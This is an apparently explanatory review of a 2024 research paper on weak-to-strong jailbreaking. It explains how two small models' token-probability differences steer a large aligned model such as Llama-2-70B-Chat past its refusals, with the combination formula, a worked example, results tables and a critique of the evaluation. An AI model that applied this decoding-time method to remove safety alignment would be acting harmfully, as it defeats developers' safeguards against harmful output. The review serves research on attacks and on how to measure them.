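# "Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models" (Zhao et al., 2024): method and findings

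## Background: refusals, open-weight models and the access the attack needs

Weak-to-strong jailbreaking is a technique for getting a large language model to answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. It runs two much smaller models alongside the large one, only one of which refuses harmful requests. It then uses the difference between the small models' predictions to shift the large model's choice of each word. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced the technique in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* and reported success rates above 99% on two sets of harmful requests.

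Seven researchers from the University of California, Santa Barbara, Sea AI Lab in Singapore and Carnegie Mellon University wrote the paper, with Xuandong Zhao as first author. They posted the first version on 30 January 2024. The conference version (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025, and they last revised the preprint that same month.

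### How a model writes, and how it learns to refuse

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. This distribution can put nearly all of the probability on one token, such as "Paris" after "The capital of France is", or spread it over many, as after "She opened the". The software draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Whoever runs this software can change the probabilities before each draw without changing the model itself.

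Developers usually build a chat model in two stages. They first pre-train it on a very large and varied body of text, which gives it fluency and most of its factual knowledge. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov et al., 2023) notes that a pre-trained model typically needs careful prompting before it will perform a task. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller, curated set of examples to teach it to follow instructions. This second stage includes safety alignment, the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

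Llama-2, the family of Meta models at the centre of the paper, includes a pre-trained version, Llama-2, and an aligned version, Llama-2-Chat. Each comes in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B). Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. All of these models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own machines.

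When a user asks an aligned model for help with a crime, it puts most of its probability on opening tokens such as "Sorry" or "No" and little on "Sure". The model may still retain what it learned about the subject in pre-training. A jailbreak is any technique that gets an aligned model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. Many jailbreaks change the prompt, for example by wrapping the request in a cipher or attaching a string of characters found by an optimisation program. Others alter the model's weights through further training. Zhao and colleagues leave both the prompt and the target model's weights alone and change the token probabilities just before each token is sampled, so that "Sure" can become more likely than "Sorry".

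### Adding the difference between two small models

The arithmetic behind this comes from *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), a method meant to keep GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from producing toxic text. Liu, Sap and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, the expert, on online comments that no human rater had marked as toxic. They fine-tuned a second copy, the anti-expert, on comments that at least half of the raters had marked as toxic. At each step they subtracted the anti-expert's score for a token from the expert's, multiplied the difference by a chosen strength, and added the result to the score from the model they were steering. A token's score stays the same if the expert and anti-expert agree on it, and drops if the anti-expert scores it much higher than the expert does.

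Steering worked well even with small helpers. For the largest GPT-2 in the experiment, helpers built on the smallest GPT-2 reduced the chance of at least one toxic output among 25 continuations of a harmless prompt from 52% to 12%. Helpers as large as the target model reduced it to 13%.

The calculation does not inherently favour safe output, though. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained one helper model on positive film reviews and another on negative ones, then used the pair to steer GPT-2 toward either tone. On prompts that GPT-2 alone continued in a positive tone 99% of the time, steering toward a negative tone reduced that figure to 36%.

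Two years later, Mitchell and colleagues used the same sum to study which abilities come from pre-training and which from fine-tuning, and whether the first could be taken from a large model and combined with the second from a small one. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, takes the difference between a small fine-tuned model and its own pre-trained version, which they call the "behavior delta", and adds it to a large pre-trained model. For example, when asked where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, the small fine-tuned model gives high probability to cities, but not to the right one. The large pre-trained model gives probability to the right city, but also to the year of birth. The combination favours the right city. Across three model families, this method captured nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy between the small fine-tuned model and the large fine-tuned one.

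The third predecessor, *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024), appeared in the same month as the attack. Its first author had also led the DExperts work. The method, proxy-tuning, used a pair of 7B models to steer the pre-trained Llama-2-70B towards the behaviour of a chat model. Averaged over tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety, it closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70B model and Llama-2-70B-Chat. On a test that prompts a model to continue a list of hateful statements, the share of toxic output fell from 67% to zero. A 7B pair could therefore transfer most of the effect of safety training to a model ten times the size of either, which makes it less surprising that a 7B pair could also transfer the removal of that training.

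Zhao and colleagues use this approach to remove safety alignment. They start with a large safety-aligned model and add to its predictions the difference in going from a small safe model to a small unsafe one. The method is otherwise the same as in the three earlier works, all of which the paper credits.

Three weeks later Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), mostly at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, posted *Emulated Disalignment*, which describes a related attack that needs no training. The attack contrasts a pre-trained model with its own aligned version and pushes the pre-trained model further in the direction opposite to alignment. They reason that the difference between the two versions records what safety training rewarded, so reversing it produces a model that safety training would have penalised. On this view, more thorough alignment gives an attacker a better signal to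 invert. For the Llama-2 family, the pre-trained model prompted to misbehave gave harmful replies 21% of the time on average, and the attack raised this to 37%. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

The two attacks are closely related, but Zhou and colleagues start from a model that never learned to refuse and make it more harmful, while Zhao and colleagues start from one that does refuse. Zhao and colleagues' attack first requires fine-tuning a small model to be unsafe.

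### What the attacker must have

The attacker needs the target's full next-token distribution at every step, because the method reweights all of it. The small models must also share the target's vocabulary so that their scores can be combined with the target's token by token. Models from one family usually share a vocabulary, and in their main experiments Zhao and colleagues attacked each model with 7B models from its own family. For models with different vocabularies, they point to existing techniques for matching tokens.

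The paper's account of these requirements changed between versions. The first version had a table of what each kind of jailbreak must be able to modify (input strings, system prompts, model weights or the decoding method, which is how the software draws tokens), with every entry for the new attack left blank. According to the accompanying text, the attack "does not rely on any assumptions about the adversary's capabilities". The same version later referred to "minimal assumptions", a different claim. Neither claim fits well with a method that changes how the target's tokens are chosen.

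The ICML version adds an appendix on the threat model (what an attacker can see and do). It calls the setting white-box, meaning that the attacker has the target's parameters and runs the model locally, and it gives open-weight models such as Llama and Mistral as the realistic case. This description is better, though if anything it assumes slightly more access than the attack needs, because the attack uses only the target's output probabilities. A company that served complete output distributions over the internet would expose its model just as much, but in practice people get these distributions by downloading the weights.

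### How much closed models reveal

Zhao and colleagues ran their experiments on open-weight models and consider the attack feasible in theory, but unverified, against closed ones. Feasibility there depends on what companies return through their APIs, which outside programs use to send requests to a model. Some APIs return log-probabilities (the logarithms of token probabilities, which serve the same purpose), but only for the few most likely tokens at each position.

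The number of top token log probabilities available through OpenAI's API has changed over time. For the DExperts experiments in 2021, the API returned the top 100 for GPT-3, which was enough to cut toxicity about as far as on GPT-2. By the time of the proxy-tuning paper, the limit for GPT-3.5 was five. That API also would not continue a partly written reply, so Liu and colleagues could apply their method only to one-token answers and used multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide the company has since archived, also gives a limit of five. Later documentation for OpenAI's Java library, *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*, gives a limit of 20, compared with the 32,000 tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary.

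OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat API, warns that support for individual settings differs by model, particularly among the newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. On the company's developer forum, a user in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* wrote that no reasoning model had ever offered log-probabilities. Another user, in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reported getting them from GPT-5.1 after turning its reasoning off. These are users' reports, not company policy, but they are consistent with the warning.

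Google has at least partly done the opposite. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that Gemini models on Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform, would show the probabilities of the chosen token and its top alternatives, and the Google Cloud reference describes the same output. A developer has since complained on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API*, that a newer interface lacks the feature.

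None of these documents describes access to the full distribution that the published attack uses. This limit does not fully protect closed models, since *JULI* (Wang, Hu and Wagner, 2025) later jailbroke Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro through its API.

### Why not fine-tune the large model directly?

The main objection to the paper is that someone who holds the weights of Llama-2-70B-Chat can fine-tune it until it stops refusing, and then doesn't need the two extra models the attack uses. Zhao et al. accept most of this premise. They call adversarial fine-tuning the most effective jailbreak, since it can remove the safety protection completely and leave the model as useful as before. They also use it to make their own small unsafe model.

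Zhao et al. reply that fine-tuning a 70B model takes a great deal of hardware, while fine-tuning a 7B model takes little. They did not have the computing power to fine-tune the 70B model, so their direct comparison of the two approaches stops at 13B. Each 7B helper has a tenth of the 70B target's parameters, so running the pair adds only about 20% to the computation for each query. One unsafe 7B model can also be used against several targets, and they used the same Llama-2 one against both the 13B and the 70B model.

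The reply seems right, but the saving is smaller than some of the paper's framing implies. The ICML paper's lay summary says that people can bypass safety measures "even without using powerful computers", but the attacker still has to run a 70B model, and the paper's experiments used twelve A100s, which are data-centre graphics processors. There are also less demanding forms of fine-tuning. In the proxy-tuning paper, Liu and colleagues mention a large body of work on adapting big models by updating only a small number of parameters. They object that those methods require access to the weights, but the attacker in this threat model has that access. The method's advantage is therefore greatest for somebody who can run a very large model but cannot train it even with these lighter methods, and it is unclear how many such people there are.

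An attacker could instead download the pre-trained Llama-2-70B, which has had no safety alignment. This model readily continues hateful text but is poor at answering what people ask. In the proxy-tuning results, it had a win rate of 3.7% on a benchmark of open-ended instructions, against 90.4% for the chat version. An attacker who wants useful answers therefore has reason to prefer the aligned model with its refusals overridden.

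## Why the attack works: early-token differences and the rule that uses them

Before describing the attack, Zhao and colleagues ask where in a reply a safe model and an unsafe one differ. If the differences are mainly in the opening words, steering the large model there might be enough, and it could write most of the rest from its own knowledge. If the models differed throughout the reply, an attacker would have to override the large model at nearly every word, and the output would be little better than the small unsafe model's own.

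### Measuring the gap token by token

For the measurement, Zhao and colleagues used two safe models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat, and one unsafe model, a copy of the 7B chat model that they had fine-tuned until it answered more than 95% of harmful questions. They took harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used test set of 520 such requests, and ordinary questions from a public question-answering collection.

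The unsafe model wrote a reply of up to 256 tokens to each question. At every position, all three models computed a next-token distribution from the question and the reply so far, and the researchers recorded how far apart the distributions were. They averaged the results over 500 samples.

Their main measure was the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they separate. It compares the two models' probabilities for each token in the vocabulary and gives most weight to the tokens that the safe model considers likely:

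KL divergence = sum over all tokens of: safe × log(safe ÷ unsafe)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the safe model gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 and the unsafe model gives them 0.05 and 0.95, the KL divergence is about 2.65. If the safe model gives each token 0.50 and the unsafe model gives them 0.52 and 0.48, the divergence is below 0.001.

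In the experiment, the divergence was high for the first tokens of the reply and then fell. The same pattern appeared when the researchers added an adversarial prompt (text designed to provoke a harmful answer). The safe and unsafe models' ten highest-ranked tokens overlapped by about 50% at the start, and the overlap rose to over 60% as the reply grew longer.

The safe 13B model diverged from the unsafe 7B model more than the safe 7B model did. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the stronger model resists harmful input better. They may be right, but the comparison cannot establish this, because the 13B model was trained separately and would differ from both 7B models in any case. The unsafe model is a modified copy of the safe 7B model, so those two should be similar in many ways unrelated to safety.

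### What the measurement supports

Because the unsafe model supplied every token, the safe models were always given a reply that had already begun to comply. Given the first part of a harmful answer, a safe model's predictions for the next word are close to an unsafe model's, and the attack relies on this weakness. If each model wrote its own reply from the start, the safe model would open with a refusal and the two texts would be very different.

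Some of the decline is unrelated to safety. The method of comparison comes from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), which tested pre-trained models against their aligned versions on 1,000 general instructions. There the aligned model wrote the text, the reverse of Zhao and colleagues' choice, and the KL divergence still fell as the reply went on. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the aligned model's chosen token was also the pre-trained model's first choice at 78% of positions and among its top three at 92%. The tokens that changed often concerned style or caution, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry".

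A long stretch of text constrains what can come next, whoever wrote it, so two competent models should agree more as the text grows. This probably explains some of the fall in divergence that Zhao and colleagues measured. The large gap at the start, where one model refuses and the other doesn't, is the part that matters for safety. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found a similar early peak in divergence between pre-trained and aligned models on harmful answers, and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for why alignment training would produce one.

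Zhao and colleagues overstate the finding in the published abstract, where they write that jailbroken and aligned models "only differ in their initial decoding distributions". In the body of the paper, they make the more careful claim that most of the shift occurs in the initial tokens. The overlap figures support the more careful claim. Even late in a reply, close to four in ten of the top-ranked tokens were not shared, so the distributions still differed, though many of those tokens may have had tiny probabilities and little effect on the text.

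### The combination rule

The attack applies one rule at every token. All three models read the same question and the same reply so far, and the software computes a new probability for each token in the vocabulary:

new probability ∝ target × (small unsafe ÷ small safe)^α

The names stand for the three models' probabilities for that token. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so after the multiplication, the software divides each result by the total to make the new probabilities add up to one. It then draws a token as usual.

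The attack depends on the ratio in the brackets, which is above 1 for tokens that the small unsafe model favours more than the small safe model does, and below 1 for tokens that it favours less. The exponent α, called the amplification factor, controls how strongly this ratio changes the large model's distribution. At α = 0 the distribution is unchanged. Zhao and colleagues report that α = 1 is enough to jailbreak the large model and that higher values can make the output more harmful.

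In logarithms the multiplication becomes an addition, which is the form that DExperts and proxy-tuning use:

log(new) = log(target) + α × (log(small unsafe) − log(small safe)) − log(total)

The last term is the same for every token and only rescales the result. The calculation therefore also works on logits, which differ from log-probabilities only by an amount that is also the same for every token.

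The rule approximates an unsafe 70B model, whose scores equal the safe 70B model's scores plus the difference between the two. An attacker who has never trained an unsafe 70B model doesn't know that difference, so the rule substitutes the difference between an unsafe and a safe 7B model. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) sets out the same identity for ordinary fine-tuning. In its experiments, adding the difference between two 1B models to an 8B model from another developer consistently made the 8B model perform better than it did alone and better than the tuned 1B model. The approximation is good to the extent that removing alignment changes a small model's predictions in the same way that it would change a large model's.

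### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose again that only two tokens are possible at the start of a reply to a harmful request. The target model is nearly certain to produce the token that begins a refusal, the small safe model is almost as certain, and the small unsafe model favors the other token. Much later in the reply, the two small models assign nearly the same probabilities to two ordinary words.

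| Position and token | Target | Small safe | Small unsafe | Result at α = 1 | Result at α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening: refuse | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Opening: comply | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Late: word A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Late: word B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

For the opening token, the ratio for "comply" is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19, and the ratio for "refuse" is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. At α = 1, multiplying these ratios by the target's probabilities gives 0.02 × 19 = 0.38 for "comply" and 0.98 × 0.053 = 0.052 for "refuse". Dividing 0.38 by the total of 0.432 raises the probability of "comply" from 0.02 to 0.88. At α = 1.5 it reaches 0.99, above the small unsafe model's 0.95.

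For the late token, the ratios are 1.04 and 0.96, which hardly alter the target's preference. Raising α to 1.5 adds only another percentage point. Zhao and colleagues connect the rule to their measurement by noting that as the small models converge, the ratio approaches 1, so the correction shrinks and the large model increasingly samples from its own distribution.

The example also shows that an attacker might want α above 1 when the target refuses more confidently. If the target refused with probability 0.999, the same pair of small models would raise the probability of "comply" to only about 0.27 at α = 1, but to 0.87 at α = 1.5. In the proxy-tuning experiments, where the small models steered towards safe and truthful answers, Liu and colleagues varied α from 0.2 to 2. Answers became steadily more truthful as α rose, but they were most informative at 0.4, possibly because stronger steering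 made the model decline more questions.

The fading tends to occur but does not hold for every token. The KL divergence gives most weight to tokens that are likely under the safe model, so it can be small even when the two models give a rare token very different probabilities. If the small safe model gives a word a probability of 0.001 and the small unsafe model gives it 0.1, the KL divergence, counting all other words as one outcome, is only about 0.1, yet the rule multiplies that word's weight by 100. The correction can therefore return late in a reply. Liu and colleagues saw something similar with proxy-tuning, which changed the model's top choice at between 14% and 25% of positions, depending on the test, and had the largest influence on the earliest tokens.

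### What the large model contributes

When α = 1, multiplying the target model's token probabilities by "small unsafe ÷ small safe" gives the same result as multiplying the small unsafe model's by "target ÷ small safe". The rule can therefore also be read as combining the small unsafe model's tendency to answer with whatever the large aligned model has learned beyond the small aligned one. This is why the attack might yield more than the small unsafe model could produce alone.

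The proxy-tuning results suggest that this benefit depends on the task. When Liu and colleagues used a 7B model trained on maths problems to steer the pre-trained Llama-2-70B, the combination solved 54% of problems, against 41% for the 7B model alone. With a 7B model trained on code, the larger model added almost nothing. The combination scored 71% on one programming test and 51% on another, against 69% and 54% for the 7B model alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger model's general pre-training helps little once the small model has specialised in a field. How much an attacker gains over the small unsafe model therefore has to be measured by experiment, since it cannot be predicted from the rule alone.

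### What "one forward pass" means

Zhao and colleagues describe the attack as needing one forward pass and no backward passes. A forward pass runs a model once to get its predictions. A backward pass computes how to change the parameters during training, or the prompt during a search for an adversarial one. By their count, attacks that optimise a prompt need about 1,000 forward and 100 backward passes, and attacks that try many sampling settings need about ten forward passes.

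When Zhao and colleagues say the attack needs one forward pass, they are counting attempts. The attacker generates one reply to each request and doesn't have to search for a prompt or a setting that works. This is a real advantage over search-based attacks, which write many replies or run many optimisation steps for the same request. Taken literally, though, the count is wrong. A language model needs a forward pass for every token it writes, and this attack needs three, one for each model, so a 256-token reply takes 768 passes.

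The table's count of zero backward passes for the attack omits the fine-tuning of the small unsafe model, while its count for direct fine-tuning is about 100. A fairer comparison would list a similar number for both methods and note that the attack runs them on a model a tenth the size. The attacker also has to fine-tune the small model only once, however many requests follow.

The extra computation per reply depends heavily on the size of the target. The two 7B models add only about 20% to the computation of a 70B model, but they more than double that of a 13B model. Waiting times can rise by more than the computation does. Liu and colleagues timed proxy-tuning, which uses the same three-model arrangement, and found that a 512-token reply from a 70B model took 88 seconds instead of 56. Across their tests, replies took about 1.4 to 1.6 times as long at 70B and 2.3 to 2.5 times as long at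 13B. Most of the delay came from running the three models one after another. A pilot version that ran them at the same time on separate processors took about as long as an ordinary tuned model.

### Comparison with forcing an opening

If safe and unsafe models differ mostly in the first few tokens, someone who runs the model could fix the first words of the reply, for example as "Sure", and let the model continue, without using any small models. Zhao and colleagues report that forcing an affirmative opening succeeds only 33% of the time on Llama 2, far below their own results.

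The figure comes from *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) and is a weak basis for the comparison. It is for their shortest opening, "Sure", and an opening only a few words longer succeeded 69% of the time on the same model. That model was also a version of Llama-2-7B that a member of the public had fine-tuned, rather than Llama-2-Chat, so its safety training may have been quite different.

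The two papers also measure success differently. Zhang and colleagues got 33% by asking another language model whether each reply was harmful. Zhao and colleagues count a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. When Zhang and colleagues scored replies similarly, by looking for negative words, even the one-word opening succeeded 79% of the time, and the longer one 90%. All of these figures include a second intervention later in the reply. Without it, the share of replies judged harmful for the longer opening fell from 69% to 64%. With more similar measures, the weak-to-strong attack's advantage over forced openings is much smaller than the gap between 99% and 33% suggests.

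Qi and colleagues ran a better test of forced openings on the right family of models. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the first part of a harmful answer to each of 330 requests and had GPT-4 judge what the model wrote next. With no such opening, the model gave no harmful replies. Its continuations were harmful in 42% of cases after 5 tokens of a harmful answer, 52% after 10, 56% after 20 and 57% after 40.

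These results partly support the early-token account. Five tokens of a harmful answer were enough to undo much of the model's safety training, but the curve then flattened. Even with 40 tokens, 43% of the continuations did not count as harmful. Some may have been late refusals, and others may have been useless text. An aligned model therefore does not always continue a harmful answer once it has begun, and the average KL divergence can fall even if the model stops in some cases.

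Weak-to-strong jailbreaking probably does better than a forced opening because the combination rule applies throughout the reply, whereas the aligned model can return to refusing once a forced opening ends. If the target starts to favour a refusal at the fiftieth token, the small safe model will probably favour one there too, but the small unsafe model will not. The ratio will then move away from 1 again and make the refusal less likely. Running the attack with the small models switched off after the opening tokens would test this explanation.

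## The paper's tests on Llama-2-70B and other models

Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on five aligned models: Llama-2-Chat at 13B and 70B; Vicuna-13B, which academic researchers built on Llama 2; and Baichuan2-13B and InternLM-20B, both from Chinese developers. The main results use 7B helpers and an α of 1.5.

### Requests and scoring

Most of the requests came from two collections, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. AdvBench has 520 requests on subjects such as cybercrime, threats and misinformation. MaliciousInstruct has 100 questions built around ten malicious aims, including fraud and sabotage. Further tests used SALAD-Bench and SORRY-Bench, which are newer and cover a wider range of harms.

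*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) found faults in both main collections, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. Twenty-four AdvBench requests are for bomb-making instructions, so the set is less varied than its size suggests. One MaliciousInstruct question is about marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places. These flaws matter little for Llama-2-70B-Chat, which refused nearly every request in both sets before the attack.

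The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), which the abstract calls the misalignment rate. Zhao and colleagues define an attack as successful if the model follows the instruction and produces "meaningful detrimental outputs". In practice, they only checked each reply against a list of refusal phrases. They took this method from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced AdvBench and defines success as a "reasonable attempt" at the request.

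A reply can avoid the listed phrases without being harmful, so Zhao and colleagues added two ratings of harmfulness. For the first, they used a reward model (a model trained on human preferences to score replies) and reversed its sign, so that worse replies score higher. For the second, GPT-4 rated replies from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (complete fulfilment of the request). It rated a random 30% of the replies, about 156 for AdvBench and 30 for MaliciousInstruct. All results are averages over three runs.

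### Results on Llama-2-70B

| Llama-2-70B-Chat | AdvBench ASR | AdvBench GPT-4 score | MaliciousInstruct ASR | MaliciousInstruct GPT-4 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.0% | 1.00 |
| GCG prompt attack | 56.2% | 3.15 | 79.0% | 3.27 |
| Best temperature | 80.3% | 1.75 | 99.0% | 2.49 |
| Best top-K | 61.9% | 1.13 | 86.0% | 2.05 |
| Best top-p | 61.3% | 1.23 | 92.0% | 2.13 |
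| Weak-to-strong | 99.2% | 4.07 | 100.0% | 4.22 |

The model refused all but about one of the 520 AdvBench requests before the attack, and only about four under it. GPT-4's average harmfulness rating of its replies rose from the minimum to slightly above 4, the level at which a reply contains explicitly prohibited content but does not completely fulfil the request.

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) attaches an optimised string of characters to the prompt. Zhao and colleagues optimised one string on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B and used it against every target, so the GCG figures measure how well a string made for other models transfers to Llama. When GCG's developers ran the optimisation directly on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack succeeded on 88% of AdvBench requests. An attacker who holds the 70B weights could also optimise directly on that model, but this would take much more computation. The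 comparison is fair to GCG as a low-computation attack, but it understates what GCG can do with the access that weak-to-strong jailbreaking assumes.

The other three baselines leave the prompt unchanged and vary how the model samples tokens. Temperature controls how evenly probability is spread across tokens, top-K restricts sampling to the K most likely tokens, and top-p restricts it to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches p. Zhao and colleagues tried 20 temperatures, nine values of K and 20 values of p, and for each request kept the reply that a scoring function rated highest.

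These baselines had up to 20 attempts at each request, while weak-to-strong had one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, object to such comparisons because a best-of-many success rate measures something different from a single-attempt rate. They sampled replies to the MaliciousInstruct requests from the 7B and 13B Llama-2-Chat models under 49 settings. A single attempt succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all of them, and the high rates came from combining varied sampling with many attempts. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the extra attempts favour the baselines, so the results, if anything, understate weak-to-strong's lead.

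### Weaker helpers and a newer target

The near-perfect results depend on a small model fine-tuned to be unsafe. When Zhao and colleagues used an untuned base model instead, the success rate on AdvBench fell to 35.7%, probably because a base model is poor at answering requests and so steers the target model less strongly towards an answer.

The attack can work even when the helper models are more than fifty times smaller than the target. With helpers of 1.3 billion parameters, made by pruning a larger Llama model, it reached an attack success rate of up to 74.0% on AdvBench against the 70B model.

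Zhao and colleagues also attacked Meta's newer Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using an unsafe version of the 8B model as a helper. The attack succeeded on over 95% of MaliciousInstruct. The output was somewhat milder than Llama-2-70B's, with a reward-model score of 3.74 compared with 4.30.

Zhao et al. tested the attack on Llama-2-13B in Chinese and French, using GPT-4 translations of 200 English questions. The attack succeeded on 94.5% of the Chinese questions and 95.0% of the French ones.

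### Targets that rarely refused to begin with

| Target, on AdvBench | ASR before | ASR after | GPT-4 score before | GPT-4 score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1.3% | 99.4% | 1.05 | 3.84 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.2% | 99.2% | 1.00 | 4.07 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 67.7% | 99.2% | 2.39 | 4.21 |
| Vicuna-13B | 85.0% | 100.0% | 3.12 | 4.23 |
| InternLM-20B | 92.1% | 100.0% | 3.37 | 4.54 |

The paper presents attack success rates above 99% on five models as a sign of a universal vulnerability. But three of the five already counted as jailbroken on most AdvBench requests without an attack. Their starting rates on MaliciousInstruct were even higher, at 82% for Baichuan2, 89% for Vicuna and 97% for InternLM. InternLM's rise to 100% therefore came from three of the 100 questions. Only the two Llama models refused nearly every request before the attack, and they come from the same family and developer.

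Chouldechova and colleagues note that a high rate before any attack can mean either that the model is unsafe or that the measurement is poor. Both seem to play a part here. The GPT-4 scores of 3.12 and 3.37 are far above the refusal level, so Vicuna and InternLM must have answered many of the requests. However, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, also used phrase matching and got only 30% for the unattacked Vicuna-7B on 50 AdvBench requests. The two teams used different model sizes and sampling settings, and may have formatted the requests differently, so the cause of the gap is unclear. The gap does suggest that 85% is not a fixed property of Vicuna.

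For these three models, the GPT-4 scores are more informative than the success rates. The scores rose by 1.1 to 1.8 points on AdvBench, which suggests that the attack made the replies more harmful even where the models already refused few requests.

### How phrase matching miscounts

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) prints a version of the refusal list, which includes "Sorry", "I cannot", "unethical" and "illegal". Any reply without a listed phrase counts as a successful attack, even if it is garbled or off topic. *HarmBench* (2024), a framework for testing jailbreaks, reports that the AdvBench check correctly classified only 28% of harmless replies from an unrelated dataset and counted the rest as successful attacks. On human-labelled replies, the check agreed with the labels about 70% of the time, compared with 93% for a classifier trained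 for *HarmBench*.

Phrase matching can greatly overstate the success of a particular attack. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and phrase matching put the attack's success rate at 96.0%. A stricter judge, which scored how specific and convincing each answer was, put it at 2.7%. They examined 50 replies from Vicuna-7B and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

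Zhao and colleagues' own results contain a similar case. The top-K search against Llama-2-70B has a success rate of 61.9% on AdvBench but an average GPT-4 score of 1.13. Since every reply scores at least 1, the replies counted as successes averaged at most about 1.2, which is barely distinguishable from refusal. The same calculation gives about 4.1 for weak-to-strong. Phrase matching therefore seems to have overstated the success of the sampling baselines much more than that of the weak-to-strong attack. It also gave the temperature search a higher success rate than GCG on AdvBench, although GPT-4 rated the GCG replies as considerably more harmful.

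The list of refusal phrases is in English, so it can miss refusals in other languages. The unattacked Llama-2-13B had a success rate of 38% on the French questions, but its reward-model score was 0.90, lower than the 1.12 it received on AdvBench, where it refused almost everything. Many of the French "successes" were therefore probably refusals. In one of the paper's examples, Vicuna answered an English request with a refusal in Chinese, which the list would also miss.

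The check can also count a compliant answer as a refusal. One sample answer from the small unsafe model calls the act illegal and then starts to explain it. If the list that Zhao and colleagues used includes "illegal", this answer counts as a refusal.

A GPT-4 judge also overrates replies, but by less than phrase matching does. Souly and colleagues collected human ratings of 1,361 replies and put all the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, phrase matching scored 0.48 above the human ratings and a GPT-4 judge scored 0.21 above them. Most of the jailbreaks they examined alter the prompt, which can make a model write nonsense that happens to contain no refusal phrases. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking leaves the request in plain language, so this is less likely.

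### The human check

Zhao and colleagues had crowd workers rate 100 replies that the attacked Llama-2-13B gave to MaliciousInstruct questions, on a scale from 0 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (extreme harm). Two workers rated each reply, and the researchers kept the higher rating. In all 100 cases, the workers agreed with the phrase-matching check on whether the attack had succeeded.

This confirms that the attacked model was answering, but it is a weak test of phrase matching. The attack's success rate on these questions was 99%, so labeling every reply a success would have matched the workers' judgments almost as often. Phrase matching is most likely to fail on replies from unattacked models and from the sampling baselines, which the workers did not judge.

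Agreement on the degree of harm was much lower. The workers' ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the reward model's scores and 0.47 with GPT-4's. Each automated score therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the human ratings, although Zhao and colleagues call the correlations strong. The correlations would probably have been higher if the sample had included refusals, because correlations tend to be lower when nearly all the items are alike, as these harmful replies were. Even so, small differences in harm scores between attacked models may not reflect real differences in harm.

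### What the large model adds

The small unsafe Llama-2-7B, used alone, had a success rate of 96.5% on AdvBench and 99.0% on MaliciousInstruct. An attacker who only wanted to avoid refusals would therefore not need a 70B model. The attack has an advantage only if the large model gives more harmful or more useful answers than the small one.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the attacked large model produces more harmful answers than the small unsafe model used to steer it, and their GPT-4 scores support this. On AdvBench, the average score was 3.47 for the small unsafe model, 3.84 for the attacked 13B model and 4.07 for the attacked 70B model. On MaliciousInstruct, the averages were 3.66, 4.09 and 4.22. In the other two model families, the attacked model also scored higher than the 7B unsafe model. For example, InternLM's score on AdvBench rose from 3.87 to 4.54.

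The reward model gives a less consistent picture. InternLM's score on AdvBench hardly moved, from 4.89 for the 7B helper to 4.99 for the attacked 20B model, and on MaliciousInstruct it fell slightly while GPT-4's rating rose by half a point. For Llama, the reward-model scores can be set beside those of a 13B model that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned directly to be unsafe:

| Llama-2 model, reward-model harm score | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
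|---|---|---|
| Small unsafe 7B | 3.36 | 3.14 |
| 13B, fine-tuned directly | 3.73 | 3.47 |
| 13B, weak-to-strong | 3.85 | 4.29 |
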